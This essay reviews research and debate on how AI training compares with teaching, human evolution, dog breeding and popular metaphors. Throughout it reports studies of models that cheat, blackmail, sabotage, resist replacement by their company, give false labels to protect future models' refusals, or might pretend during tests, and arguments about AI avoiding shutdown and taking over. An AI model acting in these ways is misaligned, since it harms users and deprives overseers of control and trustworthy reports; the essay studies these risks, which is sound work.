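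Simple arithmetic offers a plainer explanation for some of the effect than the idea that the model understood it had permission. Suppose a model can either cheat or not, and gives cheating a probability p. Training on an example of cheating raises the score behind that choice in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.1, this factor is 0.9. If an instruction to cheat has already raised p to 0.9, the factor is only 0.1, so there is much less change to carry over to other situations.

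Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. In most settings, instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training were also better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But none of the instructions made Qwen 2 cheat before training, and several still helped prevent it from learning to cheat. The instructions may have raised the probability of cheating too little to show up in the samples, or their meaning may also matter.

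Other results don't fit the idea of a pupil who understands permission. One instruction meant to reduce flattery told the model to treat the user's solution as correct, and changing its first word from "Behave" to "Respond" made it far less effective. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the training instruction, they nearly always did. Some also often did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A pupil would take that as a prohibition, but these models seem to have responded more to the words it shared with the training instruction than to its meaning.

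### Actions with and without reasons

The strongest evidence that giving reasons helps comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people in simulated workplaces. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried training on examples of good behavior. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, and selected about 10,000 transcripts in which it refrained. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average misconduct rate from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

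They then produced new transcripts with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still refrained every time, but it more often explained its decision by discussing its obligations. Training on the best set of these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%. The gap remained similar when the researchers trained each version on 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain it. But the added instruction may have improved the answers in other ways, such as making them more thorough.

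A different, much smaller dataset worked at least as well. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself never has to resist temptation. Training on about three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice led to a misconduct rate of about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of its conduct.

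The advice had to be good, not just discuss ethics. In the final step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. We can't tell from the experiment whether the rewriting helped by improving the reasons or the recommendations.

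Training on examples of good conduct can also work too narrowly, like teaching to the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kinds of training.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated reasons from examples more cleanly. They trained two copies of a small pretrained model on different documents about how an assistant ought to behave. One set of documents explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by the value of affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options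 in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The conversations were consistent with both values, and the documents determined which one each model learned from them.

The method also worked on a more serious problem. In tests where an AI agent learns that its company may replace it, training on explanatory documents and then on examples reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, training on examples that included written reasoning reduced it to 48% and 14%, but with enough of these examples, the second model did about as well as it had with the documents.

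Li and colleagues compared a short list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to stop a model from twisting its own rules to justify harm. In one model, this happened in 20% of cases with the short list, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. A teacher might have predicted the advantage of explanations, but the detailed rules also helped, which shows that giving reasons is not the only way to make a lesson carry over.

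### Why the comparison sometimes works

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why reasons and permission matter in training, although adjusting a network's weights doesn't obviously require either. To predict human text, a network has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say. Later training makes some of these characters more likely than others in the role of the assistant. The paper suggests asking, for each training example, what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

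Suppose a reader thinks that one programmer in 100 is malicious, that malicious programmers put a security hole in half their programs, and that honest ones do so by accident in one program in 100. One flawed program then raises the chance that its author is malicious from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. If the customer asked for the flaw, honest and malicious programmers are equally likely to include it, so the chance stays at 1%. The figures are invented, and nobody has shown that training follows this calculation closely, but the example illustrates why the same code could have such different effects.

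Marks and colleagues make the same point with the example of a child. Praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act. They call the training of language models "quite unlike" human learning, but say the comparison works because the network has learned from text how people's actions, motives and circumstances go together. Explaining a behavior helps because it narrows down the kind of character who would act that way. An assistant that refuses to blackmail someone might be ethical, timid or busy with another task, and an explanation makes it clearer which.

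Some direct evidence supports this. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger with emergent misalignment. The pattern also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and the researchers could increase or reduce the misconduct by strengthening or weakening the pattern. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

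Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil character. Before any harmful training, they compared a model's internal activity on each test question with its activity on the harmful training data. The less similar the two were, the less harmful the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, roughly halved the misalignment even though the content was the same. If the model had adopted a new character throughout, its misalignment should not depend so heavily on format.

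They also compared these models with ones they had simply instructed to be evil. The average correlation was close to zero, but it was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the average suggests. The effect of format is still good evidence that training does not just switch one character for another. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models have characters that appear only in certain contexts, which would fit both sets of results better.

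Similar effects occur in models that do not write as a character. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied reward models, which only score other models' answers. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful preferences in a single subject, one of them preferred the harmful answer between 86% and 97% of the time in seven other subjects, up from 0%. Harmless training had no such effect. Developers build reward models from language models, so patterns learned from human characters could still contribute. The explanation accounts less well for subliminal learning, because a scrambled list of numbers gives no indication of its writer's character.

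### Models that seem to pretend

A model can pass every test and misbehave elsewhere without any pretence, though the teaching metaphor makes it look like a pupil who pretends to agree. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them normal and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its behaviour depended on the subject of fish, and nothing suggests that it depended on who was watching.

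MacDiarmid and colleagues saw something similar in more realistic training. Safety training on conversations removed the misalignment in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. The safety examples may have had little effect outside the kind of situation they covered.

A model is pretending only if it behaves well because of what would follow if it did not. To test for that, researchers have to change what the model believes about the consequences while keeping the task the same. Lynch and colleagues did this in their labelling experiment, where some Claude models gave false labels to protect refusals in future models. A pretender would need a similar motive, so the result makes pretence a serious possibility, but it is not evidence that any particular model that passes a safety test is pretending. Developers can look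 for a missed subject by testing more widely, but they would need to disguise their tests to catch a pretender.

### Models trained mainly by reinforcement learning

If the comparison with teaching works because models have learned from human text, it should fail for systems that have not. A network that starts from random weights and learns a game only from its score has not learned any human characters to draw on. Telling it that a shortcut is allowed would make no difference unless training had already connected those words with the score.

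Language models are a mixed case, because they begin with human text and then go through more and more reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result suggests that the wording of a request still matters at that stage. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and high-quality examples lasted through further reinforcement learning, but they had chosen tasks for that experiment that rewarded harmless behaviour. They say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in tasks that encourage this. An update that follows successful cheating makes cheating more likely, even if the model saw explanations of honesty earlier. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character accounts for, and whether that will change as training changes.

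The word "teach" makes it easy to forget these conditions. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model "must learn why" good behaviour makes sense. Without the classroom language, their finding is that training on answers with good explanations reduced misconduct in the tested situations more than training on the same actions without explanations. This result is useful and held in some situations quite unlike the training data, but it does not establish that the model holds those reasons as its own. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think", and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

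## The comparison with human evolution

Developers who explain their reasons to a model hope it will come to share them. Many researchers who worry about AI doubt that current training methods can ensure this, and they often cite human evolution as a comparison to support their doubt. Specialists have argued for and against this comparison in unusual detail.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists measure an organism's success at this by its inclusive genetic fitness, which counts copies passed on through relatives as well as offspring. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and both usually increased their fitness. People today still want food and sex, but they use contraception, and hardly anyone wants fitness for its own sake. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes remarks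 in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that people who did would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

The analogy is that selection shaped humans according to one measure but they came to want other things, so training a model according to one measure may also give it other goals.

Under certain assumptions, the two processes even follow similar equations. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that selection is then expected to move each trait in the direction that raises fitness. For a single trait, biologists write this as:

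change in average trait = heritable variation in the trait × slope of relative fitness for that trait

Gradient descent changes a weight in much the same way, with the learning rate in place of heritable variation. But the equation describes how a trait changes without specifying what the resulting organism wants. The formula for reinforcement learning likewise doesn't specify what the resulting model wants.

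Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a stronger argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that an AI system will at some point become good at subjects far outside its training, much as humans reached the moon even though evolution had not selected them for rocket engineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He expects the system's good behaviour to break down at the same time, because "capabilities generalize further than alignment".

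His reason is that accurate beliefs and sound planning help with almost any goal, so many kinds of training teach the same ways of thinking. He compares these ways of thinking to a well that minds slide into, whatever their goals. Literally, he claims that training can make a system think well without determining what it will use that thinking for. A system that thinks well will notice that it can achieve most goals better if nobody switches it off, which gives it a reason to abandon a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

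In Soares's example, an imaginary company called OpenMind trains its systems to follow instructions, allow people to remove them from video games and answer moral questions correctly. The training works until one system's abilities leap ahead and it starts trying to avoid shutdown. Soares therefore thinks that a model's good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way. He admits that this makes his view hard to test in advance. He says he might change his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence better, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without such a change in behavior, but he doesn't specify the thresholds.

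Yudkowsky and Soares used the comparison again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The comparison supports only part of this thesis. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. The book argues that nobody could have predicted this from what selection favoured, and that the link between an AI's training and its aims will be just as hard to predict. The rest of the case for the thesis is that developers will miss some of the resulting problems and fail to correct others, and that some will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs.

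Even then, an AI with strange aims might not kill everyone. Transformer's *Book Review* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve human aims better.

### Whether evolution failed

Some critics deny that humans have departed in any important way from what selection favoured. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), argues that intelligence enormously increased human fitness. He adds that if intelligent species commonly stopped reproducing, we should expect to find traces of intelligent dinosaurs that died out. Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), argues that selection favoured particular traits, such as a liking for sweet food, and that people still have them. On this view, the analogy suggests that AI systems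 will mostly do what training selected them to do.

Byrnes tests these objections with a story about a designer called Ev. Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago to maximise their genetic fitness, then leaves them alone. When she returns in 2025, she finds an enormous population, but birth rates below replacement level in most countries. Whether this pleases her depends on exactly what she wanted, and the story can't settle that, because evolution did not want anything. Either way, video games, weight-loss drugs and ice cream would surprise her.

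Her surprise is enough to support the basic analogy, which is about what people want rather than how many of them there are. A model could likewise score well for years while pursuing something its developers never intended. But Cannell's point counts against the idea that pursuing a different goal must defeat the original one.

### Separate training runs

The researcher Quintin Pope argued in detail against the comparison in two essays from 2023, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He concludes that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data, because each person's brain starts afresh and learns from its own surroundings from birth to death. People who use the analogy often treat life in the ancestral environment as training and modern life as deployment, as if the same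 person had learned in prehistoric Africa and then moved to a city full of supermarkets. Two separately trained systems usually differ more than one system does when its surroundings change, so the comparison exaggerates how far a trained model is likely to stray.

Pope compares the genome to a model's training code, the connections between brain cells to the model's weights, and the activity of those cells to the numbers the model calculates for each input. Natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up a learner, so it has little direct effect on what the learner comes to know or want, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights directly.

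He also points out that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour people who valued it. He says that hoping they would come to value it anyway is like trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can only choose the shape of its fuselage at takeoff. A language model, by contrast, learns a great deal from text about what people value before developers start to shape its aims, so developers can try to strengthen the influence of those concepts on its behaviour.

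Pope is right about the separate training runs, but this weakens the analogy less than it might seem. Suppose a biology student learns at 20 that her tastes evolved because they helped to spread genes. She has acquired the concept of fitness within one continuous life, but she doesn't start wanting as many descendants as possible. Soares similarly observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness. An important difference from training is that nothing rewards the student for valuing fitness once she understands it, whereas developers can reward a model for acting on the values they want it to have.

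Pope considers learning within a lifetime a better comparison than evolution, because brains and language models both learn largely by prediction, with some reinforcement. He says people like ice cream because eating it triggers a reward in the brain, which makes them more likely to seek it out again. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He accepts that this is not easy, since developers often use learned scoring systems, and nobody knows exactly what those systems will score highly.

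It may not be enough either. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then gave violent advice, though their training examples contained none. Learning within a lifetime also leaves a gap between what is rewarding and what a person wants. Byrnes says he doesn't want to take cocaine, however rewarding it might be. That gap is good for him, and a similar one might be good in a model that would otherwise care only about its score.

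### Genes and weights

A human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that selection could build only a handful of bits of information into our ancestors' genes in each generation. Gradient descent can adjust every weight with each batch of text.

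Pope thinks developers have much better control over a network's aims than natural selection had over ours, because they can adjust the network directly. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same difference makes genuine kindness in AI less likely. They argue that early humans benefited from being seen as good friends, but human genes were too few to encode everything needed to fake friendship. The simpler solution was for people to really care about their friends. Gradient descent can encode a vast number of patterns of friendly conversation in a network, which makes the simpler solution less necessary.

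This is a guess about what a network learns most easily in training. A network can produce friendly text without being friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training on advice about other people's dilemmas reduced a model's own misconduct in quite different situations, which is hard to explain if the model had learned only patterns of conversation.

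If evolution and training differ too much for us to expect human kindness to reappear in AI, anyone who relies on the analogy also needs a reason to expect the human departure from fitness to reappear. One possible answer is that evolution shows that outcomes are unpredictable, which applies to both. But an unpredictable outcome is not necessarily bad, so this answer also requires showing that few of the possible aims would be acceptable. The supplement advises readers to use narrow biological analogies "with care" and warns against general ones.

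### Breeding, testing and correction

Nobody supervised human evolution, a point the philosopher Will MacAskill emphasized in his review of the book. He wrote that nobody was trying to produce creatures that would pursue fitness in new surroundings, whereas developers are trying to make models behave well in new situations. They can test a model in a wide range of environments, including ones designed to expose its faults, and can partly inspect its internal workings. They can also train it away from a desire for power, which natural selection often favored.

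*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests dogs as a closer comparison. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and control their surroundings, much as developers choose a model's data and rewards. Compared with wolves, dogs have lower stress hormone levels and respond more strongly to human faces, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

The essay does not claim that this proves AI will be safe. Superintelligent dogs might fill the world with ideal owners and get rid of the existing ones. It also points out that breeders have to wait for useful mutations, while gradient descent can adjust every weight after every example. But narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, as in emergent misalignment, whereas recent rewards rarely change people's values so much.

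Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, answered MacAskill in *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He agrees that developers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thinks these are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He expects developers to find corrections that look convincing but then fail under pressure.

Bensinger offers another comparison, in which a ruler gives a general only one new soldier a day. The slow buildup does not make the ruler safe, because tests done while the general is too weak to stage a coup are not reliable evidence of what he will do once he could succeed. This comparison fits AI development better than evolution does, since the ruler can watch the general and try to correct him. It supports the claim that tests can miss an aim that becomes visible only when an opportunity arises.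 But it does not help estimate how likely training is to produce such an aim, because the story starts with a general who might want power.

MacAskill replied in the comments that he too takes the risk seriously, and he mentioned an estimate of 1% to 10%. He disagrees with the book's confidence. If today's safety work is useful but insufficient, he asked, how can anyone be so sure it will remain insufficient, even with help from more capable AI?

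Byrnes takes a position between them. Ev left her humans alone for 100,000 years, and he accepts that supervising an AI while it works would be a big improvement on that. But he is not confident that people will stay involved in every step as AI systems develop new ideas and technologies.

### Whether the change would be sudden

Soares's argument also relies on how quickly humans overtook other animals. Pope attributes this to culture. Most of what other animals learn is lost when they die, so their species accumulate information mainly through genes. Humans also pass on some of what they learn.

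He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one per generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. These numbers are rough guesses, and he counts an update in one brain as equal to a step of selection. But even if the result were a hundred times too high, culture would still be about 1,000 times as fast.

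Developers can't make a similar gain by preserving learning that would otherwise be lost, because they spend most of their computing power on training a few large models, not on millions of short-lived ones whose knowledge they throw away. Pope therefore concludes that the human jump is no evidence that AI will make a similar one. The essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy.

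He still thinks rapid progress could come by other routes, such as AI systems speeding up AI research or gathering their own new training data. He expects most safety methods to keep working through such progress, because methods developed for one kind of model have tended to work on the next after some adjustment.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope sets too high a standard. If people had to disregard every precedent whose mechanism they understood and found not to apply directly, they would have to throw out most arguments from precedent. But Pope's standard seems reasonable if the mechanism he identifies explains the whole jump, because a precedent is most useful when nobody knows why it happened.

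The weaker point is the claim that culture explains the whole jump. A commenter on Pope's essay noted that farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups that already had culture. Byrnes argues that passing on ideas is only part of the explanation, because people also judge which ideas make sense and build on the ones that survive. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. In January 2025 he thought publicly available AI could not yet do all of this to any significant degree. He expected the change, when it came, to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

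In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an AI can learn from its own attempts without having to judge them itself. Byrnes is more concerned with subjects such as military strategy and running a business, which have no such check.

A sudden jump in ability would not necessarily bring a sudden failure of good behaviour. Byrnes describes an opposing argument that aims generalize further than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one, and an AI that firmly objected could keep its objection while learning more biology. Soares would reply that training may produce only a shallow habit of objecting, and we cannot tell from the human jump in ability whether a model has a firm objection or only the habit.

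### Possible, likely or sudden

People use the comparison with evolution to argue that misaligned aims are possible, that they are likely, and that they will appear suddenly. The four questions for judging an analogy give a different result for each conclusion.

| Question | Misaligned aims are possible | Misaligned aims are likely | Misaligned aims will appear suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is true of humans? | Selection favoured fitness, but people want other things | The same, but humans are a single case | Human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards |
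| Why is it true? | Selection kept drives that worked, whatever they aimed at | Nobody had the concept of fitness, and nobody corrected the result | Probably because learning accumulated through culture |
| Is that reason present in training? | Yes, since training also strengthens whatever scores well | Only partly, since models know a lot about human values | Not in the same form, though AI research by AI could speed up progress |
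| What differences count against the conclusion? | None that rules it out | Developers adjust weights directly, run tests and retrain | Developers do not discard most of what their systems learn |

The analogy by itself supports only the claim that misaligned aims are possible, because a single case is enough to show that a process can favour one thing and produce minds that want another. Byrnes accepts evolution as such a case, but he thinks it differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions.

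Human evolution is a single case, so it can't show how often training for something fails to produce it. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the comparison, one character objects that people train AI systems for very specific tasks all the time, which contradicts the idea that training for something cannot produce it. This is a good reply to the claim that training always fails, but success at a specific task does not show what a system would do with a much wider range of options.

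The analogy gives the least support to the claim that misaligned aims will appear suddenly. That claim needs evidence about how fast AI research can accelerate and whether AI systems still behave well when it does.

Bensinger says the book's case does not rest on evolution, and he restates the argument without it. In his version, training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that balance out during training. Today's models show signs of such conflicting drives, and developers' corrections hide the resulting problems without removing their causes.

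Researchers can test these claims on models directly. Lynch and colleagues saw conduct vary from one run to the next, which fits the claim about conflicting drives. The evidence about corrections is mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues' safety training carried over poorly from conversations to some agent tasks, while Kutasov and colleagues' training carried over well. Neither result shows how a far more capable system would behave, and the human case doesn't show this either.

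## Choosing between comparisons, or doing without them

People who find the comparison with evolution unconvincing can easily pick another, and their choice often decides the conclusion. In a podcast interview, Ajeya Cotra compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, but however carefully people raise it, "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, asks why she chose a chimpanzee over a golden retriever, which he considers equally valid, and suspects that a retriever would have undermined her thesis.

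### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Barnett lists ten comparisons from discussions of AI risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that developing AI is a little like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. The journalist Ezra Klein compares it to an act of summoning, performed by coders who have no idea "what will stumble through the portal". Barnett accepts that the example of a chimpanzee is a good way to show that misalignment is possible. But he complains that speakers choose such examples for the image they evoke, and that listeners are left with a detailed picture of AI behavior that nobody has defended.

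He distinguishes three uses of analogy: to explain an unfamiliar concept, to give someone a mental picture, or to serve as an example in a reference class, which is a set of similar cases that shows how often something happens. He thinks the first two uses can be good explanations but are generally bad arguments. The third can become a serious argument only if the speaker looks for every relevant example, including those that support the opposite conclusion.

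That demand is hard to meet. Suppose the reference class is animals that people might raise. People have domesticated only a few dozen of the more than 6,000 mammal species, so counting species favours the chimpanzee. But hundreds of millions of dogs live with people and very few chimpanzees do, so counting individual animals favours the retriever. We can't work out which count to use from the properties of AI models.

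It helps more to ask why the two animals turn out differently. A chimpanzee inherits dispositions that a human upbringing does not remove, whereas a retriever puppy descends from dogs that breeders selected for friendliness. For a language model, the corresponding question is how far later training changes the dispositions that earlier training produced. The experiments of Kutasov, MacDiarmid and their colleagues showed that the evidence on this is mixed, and comparing the model to either animal does not help settle it.

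### Whether anyone can avoid analogies

Barnett wants people to replace most analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. David Manheim replied under Barnett's post that this isn't a real alternative, because the AI systems they were discussing don't exist yet and nobody has a theory of how they will think. Barnett had expected AI systems to learn human concepts from human data, fill roles designed for people and improve gradually, and he called this a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Manheim pointed out that "straightforward" is also a metaphor, which makes moving in a straight line seem simpler or better than curving or jumping. He called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and thought an open analogy at least made the reasoning clearer.

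Manheim is right about the word, but a trend is easier to check than a comparison with chimpanzees, because a forecaster can name a quantity, project it forward and compare the projection with what happens. Barnett did not do this. He predicted, for example, that oversight and regulation would increase "dramatically", but gave no measure. He had said this part of his post was a deliberately evocative picture rather than an argument, and it is about as hard to check as the pictures he criticised.

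Chris Leong replied that most people need something concrete to think with, so anyone who gives up analogies will persuade few of them. He suggested giving one comparison, then a plausible rival, and explaining which is closer to AI or where AI lies between them. Leong thought the interview with Cotra did this quite well, because the host also described the view that AI is a tool like Google Maps.

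Barnett objected that well-informed optimists no longer think of AI as a tool, so the host had chosen a weak rival comparison. Leong answered that plenty of people do, and survey evidence supports him, since "tool" is one of the public's most common metaphors for AI. But Barnett's objection still has force, because showing that a comparison is better than a weak rival shows little about the comparison itself. The rival should be one that a well-informed opponent would choose, which here was perhaps the retriever.

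Leong also defended the chimpanzee comparison as a correction to the comparison of AI to a child. Some people assume that developers can produce a moral AI by treating it well, as good parents treat a child. A chimpanzee in a human family is a reminder that a good upbringing works only on a creature with suitable dispositions. Other writers, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), contrast children with AI.

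### Reassuring pictures

In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) criticised comparisons from both camps. He considers modern AI a fundamentally new kind of thing, and he distrusts any article claiming that because AI is just like something else, it is nothing new or will certainly have some effect. The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living. Electronic computers replaced those people, but anyone who had judged the machines by their name would have missed nearly all their other uses.

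People who compare AI to Google Maps or a toaster are right that it is a product, which companies build for a purpose and can redesign. But the comparison creates a false expectation that AI will do only what its designers planned. As Cotra said in her interview, nobody writes an AI model's behaviour the way programmers wrote Google Maps. The comparison also fits some AI systems better than others. Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user, whereas an AI agent may send an email or change files itself.

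The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described a language model as stitching together sequences of words "without any reference to meaning". Barak agrees that developers train these models to reproduce the patterns in their data. But the comparison leads people to expect that a slightly better imitator will be only slightly more capable.

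Barak tests this with two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The larger version had a loss of 1.73 and the smaller one 1.97. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of 17.7% (e^(−1.73)) and 14.0% (e^(−1.97)) for the correct next piece of text. Judged as a parrot, the larger model was a little better, but it got 94.2% of three-digit subtraction problems right, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one. Barak also mentions AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict human moves and then surpassed human players by playing against itself.

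### Alarming pictures

People who call AI alien are right that its abilities and mistakes do not follow the human pattern, so human experience is an unreliable guide to them. But according to Freire and colleagues, Mitchell thinks the phrase "alien intelligence" can mislead scientists as well as the public. Aliens in films share no history or concepts with humans, and the phrase leads people to wrongly expect the same of AI. Language models learn from human writing, as Barnett points out, and companies select them for their usefulness to people.

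Barak discusses a version in which AI is the next species. On this view, human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, so an AI "brain" three times the size of ours might dominate us as we dominate chimpanzees. He replies that intelligence is not a single number. A chess player's rating can be used to predict who will win, but even pure mathematicians differ too much in their strengths and weaknesses to be ranked on one scale. He expected a long period in which AI would be far better than people at some things and worse at others. This is a good objection to ranking AI and people on a single scale, but an AI system would not need to be better at everything to do great harm.

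In the masked monster metaphor, a language model is a shapeless creature, a shoggoth, behind a friendly face. The metaphor correctly conveys that the helpful assistant is only one of the many characters a pretrained network can write. It can also lead people to expect, wrongly, that a second character with its own plans must be hiding behind the first. Barak notes that in one common reading, the monster has no personality at all. He jokes that everyone can agree with the metaphor because nobody knows what a shoggoth is.

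Yudkowsky's version, which is on Barnett's list, is an unseen actress who plays the assistant. An actress has a life and aims offstage, so anyone who uses this picture has already assumed that a network has aims apart from its characters. Klein's summoning metaphor has a similar problem, because a demon exists, with its own purposes, before anyone summons it. The metaphor does capture how developers often do not know what a new model will be like until they test it.

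Barak thinks the genie comparison describes a real problem, since developers usually have to train on a substitute for what they want. But he doubts it is insurmountable, because machine learning already has remedies, such as stopping training early. Stopping early works when developers have separate examples with trustworthy answers, which show when further training has begun to do harm. They may have no such examples for plans that people cannot judge.

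### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has used several of these comparisons. In October 2026, when he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, he compared AI to alien beings (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He has also called it a "cute tiger cub". In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any capable agent to try to stay alive and gain control, and he does not think people can keep such an agent down by force. He said the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

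Comparing an AI to a mother caring for her baby illustrates a true and useful point, that a stronger being can devote itself to a weaker one without being forced to. But a mother responds to her baby's cries largely because, over millions of years, animals that looked after their young left more descendants. A model has no equivalent of that history unless developers find training that has the same effect, and the comparison doesn't show them how.

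Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother and people to her baby also suggests that babies have more control than they do. A baby can get food and comfort by crying but cannot decide where the family lives. People in that position might be safe and well fed, but they would no longer make most of their own decisions. In remarks to CNN carried by ABC 17 News, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said Hinton's comparison was "the wrong way to frame it" and called for AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency".

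Hinton argued in 2025 that most caring AI systems would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. He has since sounded less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), published after he spoke at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, reported that he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems able to change their own code. A human mother cannot rewrite her brain, so the comparison does not help answer that question. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) introduces his talk with both the tiger cub and the mother. The two comparisons lead to opposite expectations because they differ on whether developers can instil lasting care, which we cannot learn from animals or mothers.

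### Metaphors in law and policy

Comparisons also affect what governments do about AI. In LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), Matthijs Maas collects 55 comparisons and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it or what side effects it has. Each draws attention to different policies. If officials think of AI as a product, product safety law seems to cover it, though that law may do little about risks during development. If they think of it as a weapon, they consider who might acquire it.

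Maas argues that metaphors matter at every stage, from which inventions attract investment to how courts rule. In the United States, a law called Section 230 protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a court compares a chatbot to a search engine, its developer may have some of this protection, but if the court treats the chatbot as creating new content, the developer may be liable for its false statements. In a copyright dispute, artists called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders compared the generators to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The two comparisons differ on whether the model contains copies, and a court could investigate that directly.

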